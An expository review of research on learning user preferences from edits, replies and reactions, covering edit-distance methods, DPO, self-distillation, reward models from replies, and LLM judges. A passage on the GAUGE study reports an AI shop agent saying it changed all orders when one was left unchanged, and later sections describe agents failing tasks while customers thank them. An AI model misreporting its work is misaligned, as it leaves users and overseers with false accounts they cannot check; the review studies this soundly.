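One approach changes the model's instructions without retraining it. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) describe CIPHER, software that uses GPT-4 to infer a user's preferences from their edits, such as a liking for bullet points, and stores them as short notes. When a new request comes in, CIPHER finds the most similar past requests (up to five) and collects their notes. GPT-4 merges the notes into one description and writes a draft that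 follows it, which the user then edits. If the changes are tiny, CIPHER stores the description it just used. Otherwise, it asks GPT-4 which preference would best explain the changes and stores that.

The lookup matters because people want different things in different documents. Gao and colleagues also tried two simpler methods that used the same description for all kinds of documents. On the summarisation task, the user had to edit 20% more with one method and 35% more with the other than with no learning.

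They did not retrain the model because retraining it for millions of separate users would be expensive, and the results of the safety tests it passed before release might no longer apply. Users can also read a written description and correct it. If the software had concluded from one letter that the woman dislikes all religious language, she could cross that out.

The measure of success is the total edit distance over 200 requests:

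total cost = Σ Δ(y, y′)

Here y is the draft, y′ is the version the user ends up with, and Δ is the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) one must insert, delete or replace to turn y into y′. The best versions of CIPHER cut the total Δ by 31% for summaries, from about 48,300 to 33,000, and by 73% for emails, from 31,100 to 8,400. These totals were still far above the 6,600 and 1,900 for a model that was told the true preferences.

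The "user" in these tests was also GPT-4. The researchers gave it a list of preferences for each type of document. For a report to superiors, for example, the preferences were for emails that were "structured, straight to the points, respectful", with a professional greeting and closing. The researchers had to make GPT-4 check each draft against the list before editing, because otherwise it edited every draft, even good ones. In a small check, three people edited drafts to fit assigned preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% of drafts by the model that was given the preferences.

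Edit distance is a crude measure of how much a change matters. Cutting "in a better place" from a letter changes only a few tokens, while turning the same letter into bullet points could change dozens. An unedited draft has an edit distance of zero, even if the user threw it away.

### Three ways to learn from one edit

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) retrain the model and point out that a single edit can serve as three kinds of training data. Suppose the request is x, the model's draft is y and the user's version is y′.

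The developer can train the model to imitate the user's edited version, y′, making it more probable by maximising log π(y′|x). This method ignores the model's draft. It also treats the edited version as the goal, though the user may have stopped editing once the text was passable.

The developer can instead treat the edit as a preference pair, in which y′ beats y. Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO) for this, which applies the Bradley-Terry model without training a separate reward model. An answer's score is how much likelier the model has become to write it since training began:

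r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model and β sets the scale. Training widens the gap between the score of y′ and the score of y.

Finally, the developer can treat the edit distance as a penalty. A second model learns to predict how much editing a draft will need, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write drafts that are predicted to need little. This method uses only the amount of editing and ignores what the user wrote.

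To work out when each method is best, Misra and colleagues assume that users tend to edit in the right direction:

q(y′|x, y) / q(y|x, y′) = π\*(y′|x) / π\*(y|x)

Here q is the probability that the user turns one text into the other, and π\* is the ideal model, meaning the one that keeps editing low without straying too far from the original model. If the ideal model would write y′ four times as often as y, the user is four times as likely to change y into y′ as to do the reverse. They also assume that the user has at least some probability γ of going straight to the best answer. It follows that

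distance from ideal after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × distance from ideal before editing

The distance compares probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the model starts 0.5 away from ideal. With a thorough user (γ = 0.8), the edited texts are at most 0.1 away, but with one who makes small changes (γ = 0.1), they could still be 0.45 away. A model that imitates the edits perfectly will be just as far from ideal as they are, and more data won't change that. So imitation is best when users edit thoroughly. The γ here is similar to the α of coactive learning, which measured how far each correction closed the gap.

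DPO has no such floor, because it only requires the edits to improve the drafts. But the drafts and edits must cover the kinds of answers the model will have to distinguish, and DPO needs more data when that coverage is poorer. Learning the cost makes the most sense when the other two methods work poorly, the amount of editing depends simply on the draft, and the original model already writes good answers fairly often.

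Misra and colleagues tested this on the tasks from Gao and colleagues, with the language model Qwen3 32B playing the user. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every preference on its list, while a "weak" user picked only a few each time. Each model trained with one of these users, and all were tested with the strong one. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

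| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As predicted, imitation improved summaries a great deal when the edits came from the strong user, but hardly at all when they came from the weak user. DPO did better than imitation with the weak user's edits, but on the strong user's summaries it did worse than no training, which the theory doesn't explain. This may be partly because DPO-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repeats before scoring.

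Training on both signals worked best for summaries but didn't help with emails from the weak user. In the last row, the software tries the trained models on incoming requests and shifts toward the one whose output needs the least editing. This came close to the best result in every column, though its largest shortfall (0.159) was almost the same as that of combined training (0.161). Misra and colleagues didn't test the cost-based method, which is hard to implement, so the only result about it is a theorem.

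### What the user knew and the model didn't

The woman improved her condolence letter by adding a memory about a bicycle, but it is dangerous to train a model to imitate that edit, because she hadn't mentioned a bicycle in her request. A model trained on many such edits could learn that good condolence letters contain a touching memory, and start inventing memories.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 notes that an AI scribe had drafted from doctor's visits and that clinicians had then edited. They estimated that more than 45% of the notes had at least one edit that the model's input did not support. The clinician may have seen a lab result or spoken to a relative, and was probably right to add that information.

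Those notes are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a stand-in from public hospital records. Small models summarised patients' hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the summaries to match the ones clinicians had written at the time. Training the small models on the raw edits made their summaries cover more of what clinicians had thought worth recording, but also made them less accurate. For one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients, and for eight of them found the original model's summary better supported by the records.

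Jeong and colleagues addressed this by having GPT-5.5 check every edit against the records and undo the unsupported ones before training. The trained model's output was then at least as well supported by the records as the untrained model's for nine of the ten patients, and the trained model kept most of its gain in coverage. They also tried to remove edits that reflected only a clinician's personal taste, which were much harder to identify. Their software's judgments matched the experts' on 13 of 25 edits, and the experts themselves were unanimous on only 16. Some of the edits it removed as personal were apparently useful, since two of the three models covered more of the clinicians' content when these edits were kept.

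### Rescoring an answer after the user's reply

Chatbot users usually reply to an answer instead of editing it. The reply may be a complaint, a clarification or a new question, and it usually doesn't contain a better answer for the model to imitate.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, rely on the fact that a model can often fix its answer once it has read the complaint. Their method, a form of self-distillation, trains the model to act from the start as it would have acted with that knowledge. It has four steps:

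1. The model receives a conversation x and writes an answer y. The software records the probability of each token in it.
2. The user sends another message, o.
3. The software adds o to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. The model doesn't write anything new. It only recalculates how probable each token of its old answer would have been.
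4. Training makes tokens more likely if their probability rose and less likely if it fell.

The signal for the token in position i is the change in its log-probability:

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer "YES or NO". The model answers that yes, water is wet, and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, which drops to 0.03 once the objection is added to the prompt. The signal for the comma is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3. If the probability of "YES" goes from 0.8 to 0.9, its signal is about +0.12. The update has little effect on "YES" but strongly discourages the model from continuing after it, whereas a thumbs-down would have applied to the whole sentence.

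A reply on a new subject should have no effect on training, and it usually has almost none. When a user asked for an email and then asked what 27 times 4 is, the training signal was close to zero throughout. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues noticed that a change of subject sometimes counted as weak approval.

The training data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, in a version that other researchers had already filtered to the roughly 3% of conversations with signs of feedback. Removing conversations without a reply left 14,000, which gave about 50,000 interactions of the form (x, y, o). The answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the models in training were rescoring other models' answers, which makes the method an approximation.

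| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, unfiltered conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts (maths and code) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
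| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

The smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers, but lost 1.2 on hard prompts. The larger model improved on every test, but by less. Two models from another family, Olmo3, each gained about one point on AlpacaEval. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's logged answers, its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from copying ChatGPT. When they trained the larger model on a random sample of conversations instead of a filtered set of the same size, it kept only about half of its AlpacaEval gain and got slightly worse at maths and code.

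The same kind of training can have larger side effects in other settings. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) applied it to maths problems, without any user replies, and raised a model's score on a competition exam from 33% to 56%, but the model's scores on science questions from another benchmark fell.

### Does this maximise what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that their method implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward r(x, y), a number for how much the user values an answer. They call the assumptions idealised. The first is that users choose their next message in proportion to the reward it leads to:

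p(o|x, y) ∝ p(o|x) exp(r(x, y, o))

The second is that the model, when it rescores an answer, follows Bayes' rule:

π(y|x, o) ∝ π(y|x) p(o|x, y)

Under these assumptions, the change in the log-probability of a whole answer, averaged over the messages the user might send, is

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where Z is the average of exp(r(x, y, o)) over the messages that users send in general.

Z depends on the answer, so raising this quantity doesn't always raise the reward, as it would if Z were constant. If one answer is better than another by the same amount whatever the user writes next, the difference between r and log Z is the same for both answers, and the better one gets no credit for being better.

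The second assumption also conflicts with the method's own example. Under Bayes' rule, a message raises the probability of answers that were likely to provoke it. "I said YES or NO only" is a likely response to a long answer and a very unlikely one to a bare "YES", so a model that followed Bayes' rule would raise the probability of the long answer. The method works because the model instead treats the complaint as an instruction and follows it. This is sensible, but it means the case for the method depends on the benchmark results and not on the proof.

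The researchers also tested whether the method could adapt a model to one person. Other language models simulated the users, with profiles such as a preference for concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. After 50 interactions, an LLM judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time. The researchers had instructed the judge to consider only qualities such as style, tone and length, and to ignore correctness. When they reversed the profile after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new preferences.

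Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, object that nobody can tell which preferences a model has learned this way, or whether they will carry over to new situations. In their version, the model keeps a written list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises it as conversations accumulate. The model sees the list when it answers and when it rescores. With summaries of past conversations added, this method beat plain self-distillation in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.5 points. A person can also read the list, which was the main attraction of the notes in CIPHER.

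### Rewriting the answer, or learning to score it

Two other methods use WildChat and turn replies into more conventional training data. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), which makes preference pairs. GPT-4o first sorts users' messages. About 27% open a conversation, 40% are new requests, 27% try the same task again with some feedback, 5% repeat it without any, and 1% express satisfaction. When a message contains feedback, a model revises its earlier answer to address it, and the revision becomes the preferred answer in a pair. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, along with a short description of the user (a "persona") based on their past messages.

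Most requests get no feedback, so RLHI uses a second method for them. The model writes 64 answers, and an existing reward model scores them, taking the user's persona into account. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair.

In *WILDREWARD*, by contrast, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on the replies themselves. A language model grades each reply on a scale: explicit rejection, pointing out an error, neutral, engaged, or explicitly satisfied. Peng and colleagues drop the neutral ones and number the other four levels from 1 to 4. The reward model learns to predict the probability that a user's satisfaction y exceeds each level, and its score for an answer is

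R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The score estimates how the user would react, and a developer can use it on answers that no user has seen.

The two teams interpret users' replies differently. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then asks how its different social classes see the custom. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback on the first answer, so they treat that answer as the worse one in a pair. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement, and would probably score the same answer 3 out of 4. Jin and colleagues find feedback for improvement in about 36% of replies after the opening message, while Peng and colleagues find negative feedback in 17%.

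Both teams discard much of their data. Jin and colleagues keep only English-speaking users with between 3 and 100 conversations. They also discard any rewrite that their reward model scores below the original, so a user's complaint affects training only if the rewrite based on it passes this check. With this quality filter, RLHI improved results in their user-based test by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 without it. Researchers dispute whether replies are too noisy to be worth training on.

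Peng and colleagues found a different problem. Users often complain when a model refuses a request, even when it was right to refuse. A language model reviewed the complaints, and the team corrected about 572 labels out of 186,000. On a test where the right answer is to refuse, the 4-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 90% of the time with the corrections and 29% without them. But on harmless requests, its accuracy was 72% with the corrections and 97% without them, so the corrected version chose refusals far too often.

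To test RLHI, Jin and colleagues set aside conversations from 100 users and had OpenAI's o3 model judge, in each user's place, whether a new answer beat ChatGPT's original one. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B won 32.5% of the time, and training on rewrites raised this to 52.0%. But it reached 46.3% when it wrote the new answers without seeing the user's feedback, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on what users had said. Training with persona-based scores raised the model's AlpacaEval result from 20.9% to 77.9%, but the same training without personas reached 77.0%. Personas had a larger effect on how well answers suited the individual user, adding 8.3 points.

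Another oddity of the RLHI data is that users' complaints are attached to answers they never read. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, Jin and colleagues had Llama regenerate the assistant's side of every conversation. If a user told ChatGPT that its essay was too short, the Llama essay that replaced it may have been long enough.

WildReward did well on some standard tests of reward models and less well on others. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on a test designed to catch reward models that favour long or polished answers over correct ones, while the best conventional model in the comparison scored 62.8%. On the widely used RewardBench it managed 86.0%, well behind the leader's 95.1%. When the team used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, the AlpacaEval score rose from 33.1% to 41.3%, and a conventional reward model achieved 37.9%. (The two teams report different starting scores for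 the same Llama model, so their gains aren't comparable.)

Peng and colleagues also tested whether their model could predict real users' reactions to 948 answers it hadn't trained on, and it did clearly better than conventional reward models. This test comes closer than the others to measuring whether the model had learned what users think, but the model had an advantage because the same labelling method produced both its training data and the labels it was tested against.

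### Values, or format, tone and accuracy?

| Test | Source of the feedback | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Simulated users | Simulated users, with small human checks |
| Misra and colleagues | Simulated users | Simulated users |
| Jeong and colleagues | Simulated edits based on clinicians' notes | Automatic scores and nurse practitioners |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, general training | Real users | LLM judges and benchmark answers |
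| Kleine Buening and colleagues, adapting to one person | Simulated users | LLM judges |
| Hwang and colleagues, written feedback | Simulated users | LLM judges |
| Jin and colleagues, conversations | Real users | LLM judges and ten outside people |
| Jin and colleagues, reasoning | Simulated users | Benchmark answers |
| Peng and colleagues | Real users | Benchmarks, and held-out users' replies as graded by an LLM |

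No one in these tests tried a model trained on their own feedback and said whether it had understood them. The coding tool Cursor has trained on live users' reactions, but the studies here used old logs or simulations. The ten people in Jin and colleagues' study preferred the trained models about 73% of the time, but they were judging answers to other people's requests.

Simulated users make the problem easier because they have a complete list of preferences before the conversation starts, and their edits and complaints follow from that list. Testing on them can show that a method recovers preferences someone has written down, but not how it performs with a person who hasn't worked out what they want or who wants two conflicting things.

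The lists are almost entirely about presentation, such as bullet points, emojis, length, formality and whether to open with praise. The real conversations also cover accuracy and following instructions. Jin and colleagues report four dimensions for their personas, which are level of expertise, amount of detail, tone and structure, though personas could in principle record something deeper. So there is decent evidence that models can learn style from edits and replies, and some evidence that they become more accurate and better at following instructions.

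The woman objected to "a better place" because her colleague isn't religious. Any of these methods would treat her objection as a matter of wording, and no test here would show whether a model had learned her actual reason.

The one clear conflict over values in this work concerns refusals. Some users objected when the model declined to help. Peng and colleagues had a language model decide which refusals were justified, and they overruled the user in those cases.

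## Who is better placed to judge, the user or an outsider?

Peng and colleagues let a language model judge users' objections to refusals. It would be odd to let one decide whether the bicycle story was worth telling, because that judgment requires different knowledge. Several studies have now compared what users and outsiders know.

### Reading other people's feelings

The user's advantage should be greatest when the question is how they feel. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* with 123 social media users in the United States. The users uploaded 729 posts they had written in the past year and marked every emotion each one expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six outside annotators then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.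 Five language models also labelled the posts.

Agreement between authors and outsiders was poor. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0 to 0.45 across the emotions. The table shows three other measures, averaged over the emotions. Precision is the share of the outsiders' labels that the author had also chosen, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the outsiders also chose. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

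| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who resembled the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotators who did not | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Annotators who resembled the author did slightly better than the others, but they still missed about 70% of the emotions the authors had marked. The language models did best because they found more of these emotions, though their labels were no more precise. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

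Outsiders were good at identifying an author's feelings when the post named them, with words such as "happy" or "thank you", and bad at it when the post didn't. One author introduced a dove called Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. A stranger might guess love and excitement but miss the optimism.

The study treats the author's own label as correct, though nobody can check it. Li and colleagues noticed some self-labels that looked careless, but kept them because no outsider could show they were wrong. Some of the posts were months old, so faulty memory may account for part of the disagreement. But more careful annotators wouldn't have solved the problem, because even a careful reader couldn't have found optimism in the post about the dove.

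### Outsiders who agree only with each other

Developers often check annotation by measuring whether annotators agree. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) shows how misleading this check can be. In the study, 179 participants played customers in written chats with what they believed was a chatbot. Human operators wrote the replies and were sometimes deliberately unhelpful. Each participant later labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and three outsiders labelled one conversation per participant.

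The outsiders agreed with each other moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.61. Their agreement with the participants was only 0.21. Gratitude had the largest gap. The outsiders agreed almost perfectly about which messages expressed it (0.96), presumably because "thank you" is easy to spot. But of the messages that either side had labelled as grateful, 56% had the label only from the outsider and just 28% had it from both. People evidently type "thank you" without feeling especially grateful. (The participants were acting out invented scenarios, so their own reports may be partly acted too.)

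*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022), which predates ChatGPT, found the same pattern in satisfaction ratings. In the study, 51 users took their own questions to people posing as a search assistant and rated each conversation from 0 to 4. Outsiders in groups of three tried to rate conversations as the user would have.

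At first the outsiders agreed with one another no better than chance. They then reconsidered their ratings, looked at each other's and discussed the remaining differences, which raised their agreement to 0.96. Their ratings matched the user's in 33% of conversations before this process and 35% after it. When the researchers merged the top two grades, which people easily confuse, the match rose from 62% to 63%. Discussion also brought the BeaverTails annotators closer together, but this study had the users' own ratings as well, which showed that the outsiders had moved closer to one another but barely closer to the users.

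Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations where the user and the outsider differed by at least two grades. The user was less satisfied in 29 of them. Users most often complained that an answer was too short to be useful, and some complained that it was too long or slow to arrive. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards doesn't have to wait for the answer or use it.

Outsiders have similar trouble with taste. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally try out language models, had annotators pick the better of two answers. They agreed 94% of the time on ordinary prompts and 40% of the time on prompts tailored to a particular user's preferences, although the second figure comes from a small sample and has a wide margin of error. On the tailored prompts, annotators had to track more requirements and judge for someone whose preferences they might not share.

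### Do users' complaints help a model learn?

If users know things that outsiders can't work out, their complaints should be worth training on. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this on WildChat and on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a site where people compare chatbots.

In one experiment, researchers took requests where the user had complained about the answer and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each. It was given the old answer and the complaint for one, and only the request for the other. The researchers then trained two older models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to imitate one set of answers or the other. GPT-4o-mini was better than most of the chatbots in the logs, so either set could improve a model. The difference between the two sets shows what the complaints added.

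| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without complaints | MT-Bench, with complaints | WildBench, without complaints | WildBench, with complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints improved results in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 short questions written for the benchmark. They made results worse every time on WildBench, which uses real requests that are about five times as long. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely.

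They also had a reward model compare the two new answers directly. On the LMSYS conversations, it preferred the answer that took the user's complaint into account only 19% of the time when given just the original request. This rose to 48% when it was also given the complaint, which is still less than half. They concluded that users' replies are useful for understanding users but noisy as training data.

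### The reply: the judge misses the fix

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They collected 1,000 real complaints, keeping only those that a language model classified as likely to improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without.

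A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the revisions in two ways. As a grader, it read the complaint and decided whether a revision had resolved it. As a pairwise judge, it saw both revisions and picked the better one.

| Result on real complaints | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved the issue, revised with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Resolved the issue, revised without it | 70% | 26% |
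| Judge preferred the version made with the complaint, all cases | 32.5% | 35% |
| Same, where only that version had resolved the issue | 34% | 54% |

The last row is the main evidence against LLM judges. It covers 215 cases for the large model and 274 for the small one in which, according to the grader, one of the two revisions fixed what the user complained about and the other didn't. For the large model, the judge picked the unfixed version 63% of the time and called the rest a tie.

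Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the same test on planted errors. They took answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code and maths, and had a model insert one of four kinds of error into each answer and write the user's complaint. In one example, a command meant to delete inactive accounts from a database would instead delete every account. The large model fixed 96% of the errors with the complaint and 86% without it, while the small model fixed 81% with it and 49% without. Even a complaint that only said the answer was wrong added about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

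When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the planted error, the judge preferred that revision 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. The judge could spot the error when nothing else differed, since it chose the original answer over the corrupted one at least 96% of the time. But rewriting changes many things at once, and revisions made without the complaint tended to change style more than substance, and those style changes seem to have swayed the judge.

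The researchers also suspect that a model can't recognise a fix it couldn't have made itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. It chose the correct one 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, and 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with the user's complaint. If they are right, LLM judges are least able to recognise the value of the information in users' complaints in the cases where it is most useful.

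### How well does the reply hold up?

The results on planted errors are more convincing than those on real complaints. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people check samples of the grader's decisions, agreement was good on planted errors (kappa 0.81 over 94 cases) but much lower on real complaints (kappa 0.24 over 63 cases). The 89% and 70% therefore come from a grader that people often disagreed with, and the same grader selected the cases for the last row of the table.

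Selecting cases this way also selects for the grader's mistakes. Suppose the complaint made no difference, so that the two revisions always succeeded or failed together. A grader that made random mistakes on 10% of revisions would still mark only the version made with the complaint as successful in about 90 of 1,000 cases. In those cases, the pairwise judge would have no fix to recognise. Random mistakes alone can't produce the gap between 89% and 70%, but they could explain part of why the judge preferred the supposed fix only 34% of the time.

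Users are also sometimes mistaken, so a revision can follow their feedback and still be wrong. If a user insists that a correct date is wrong, a model that changes it does what the user asked but makes the answer worse. The researchers told the grader to watch for new errors, but mainly asked it to judge whether the revision dealt with the complaint. They call the measure an approximation on real data, since a complaint such as "that's wrong" doesn't include the right answer. The planted errors avoid this difficulty because the model that wrote the complaints knew what the error was.

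In the study, the grader saw the complaint, but the pairwise judge did not and had to work out what was wrong with an answer. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, showing the scorer the complaint raised the result from 19% to 48%. The pairwise judge might also have done much better than 34% if it had seen the complaint.

It is unclear whether people would have done better than the LLM judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare the revisions but found it too hard, because the answers were long and covered too many subjects. An outside annotator who reads two polished answers about database commands may miss the dangerous one as easily as the LLM judge does.

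This may partly explain the poor results on WildBench. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 with the same instructions to score WildBench and MT-Bench, so a general bias against answers shaped by feedback should have appeared on both. A bias that grows with difficulty would fit the results, since WildBench is harder. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and didn't train a model on them. They expect training to give the same result. Training models as Liu's team did and scoring them on tasks with checkable answers would test this.

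The planted errors show that a correct complaint lets a model fix things it would otherwise miss, but not that a model trained on thousands of real complaints will answer other people better. Developers who filter their training data with a reward model, as Jin and colleagues did, may be throwing away some real fixes.

### What the user can't see

Outsiders can have advantages that a user usually lacks, such as an hour to check an answer, a professional qualification, written guidelines or access to records.

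A user who can't judge an answer has to decide how far to trust it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied this in people who used a chatbot to look up information. When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more and people who considered themselves familiar with the subject were less likely to end up with the right answer. People who knew more about chatbots did better.

A user may also be unable to see what the system did. In an example from *GAUGE* (2026), a study of automatic judges, a simulated customer asks a shop's AI agent to change all their pending T-shirt orders to purple V-necks. The agent reports making the changes, and the customer leaves satisfied. Human raters gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, but the agent had left one of the orders unchanged.

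Being outsiders didn't help those raters, because they had read the same reassuring conversation as the customer. They would have needed to look at the order. In another example, a person gave a maths tutor's answer 10 out of 10. The tutor had said 165, but the tutor's own working, 30 passes for each of 11 players, gives 330. An LLM judge caught that mistake. These single cases don't show how often each kind of judge fails.

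### Learning from polite customers

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model keeps training on its users' reactions and nobody checks the results. It ran 127 simulated deployments, lasting from two weeks to a year, of small Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted, and the updated model was used the next day.

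Most of the deployments took place in a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy what a shopper asked for. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well its purchases matched the requests on 50 tasks it never trained on. After two weeks, the averages for different judges were:

| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| A check of the true outcome | 63 |
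| The shopper's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after reading the shopper's reaction | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

The shopper in this experiment knew whether the purchase was right and reacted plainly. The resulting lessons contained no failures, but each deployment produced at most seven lessons in two weeks, and two of the five deployments hardly improved. Models that judged themselves learned quickly for a week and then lost most of what they had gained. In year-long deployments, the model that judged itself after reading the shopper's reaction ended with an average score of 5.

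Kongsilp then made the simulated shoppers behave more like people, who often give up politely. A separate small model used their reactions to classify which attempts had gone well. Three of the five deployments collapsed after the first night, to scores between 0 and 3, because this classifier had counted between one and three polite exits as successes. The models that collapsed had mostly stopped buying anything. In one of these deployments, a shopper wanted men's loafers and the shopping model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The classifier gave this the top score, so the shopping model trained on the failed attempt.

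Some of this comes from misreading users' reactions, and reading them more accurately helped. The next version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1% of polite exits and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of its five deployments scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but the fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite exit. The stricter check also rejected more real approval, which left the model with only about two reactions a day to learn from. By day 60, even the four good deployments had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

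The early nights mattered most. Twenty deployments used one of the readers, and seven of them learned from a failed attempt on the first night. Six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything. Kongsilp also reports that, across 97 deployments, a higher share of failures in a model's lessons correlated strongly with a poor final score. That correlation is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed can only produce failures.

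### When the customer is sincerely wrong

Reading users' reactions more accurately didn't help in the last experiment. The model handled customer service for an airline and a shop. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who couldn't see the database that recorded the result of each task. The improved reader correctly understood that the customers were pleased, but only 20% of the conversations it accepted as lessons had succeeded. In the other 80%, the customer had thanked the agent even though it had failed. One customer asked to cancel all their flights. The agent failed to do so, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed.

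After 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the larger model completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Learning from customers can't explain the whole drop, because models that learned from the true outcomes also got worse, falling to 13%. Those models learned mostly from airline tasks and got worse at other tasks. With three deployments of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% isn't statistically significant. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where models that learned from true outcomes ended at 35% and those that learned from customers' reactions ended at 2%.

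The reason is that a reaction depends on the outcome only through what the user sees:

outcome → what the user sees → the user's reaction

No step in this chain can add information about the outcome that an earlier step has lost. Bayes' rule gives the consequence for a developer who wants to know whether a thanked task succeeded:

odds of success after thanks = odds of success before × P(thanks | success) / P(thanks | failure)

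If success and failure look the same to the customer, thanks are equally likely after both. The last fraction is then 1, and the developer can't learn from the thanks which one occurred. Interpreting the thanks more cleverly wouldn't help, because it could only recover what the customer knew.

Kongsilp measured how often clear approval followed successes and failures in 292 conversations, before any training. In the shop, the reader found clear approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, a ratio of about 8. If 20% of tasks succeed, clear approval would raise the estimated chance that a task succeeded from 20% to 68%. With the airline, approval was misleading. It followed 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so it would lower the estimate from 20% to 5%. This may be because the right response to some airline requests was to refuse them, and few customers say thank you for a refusal.

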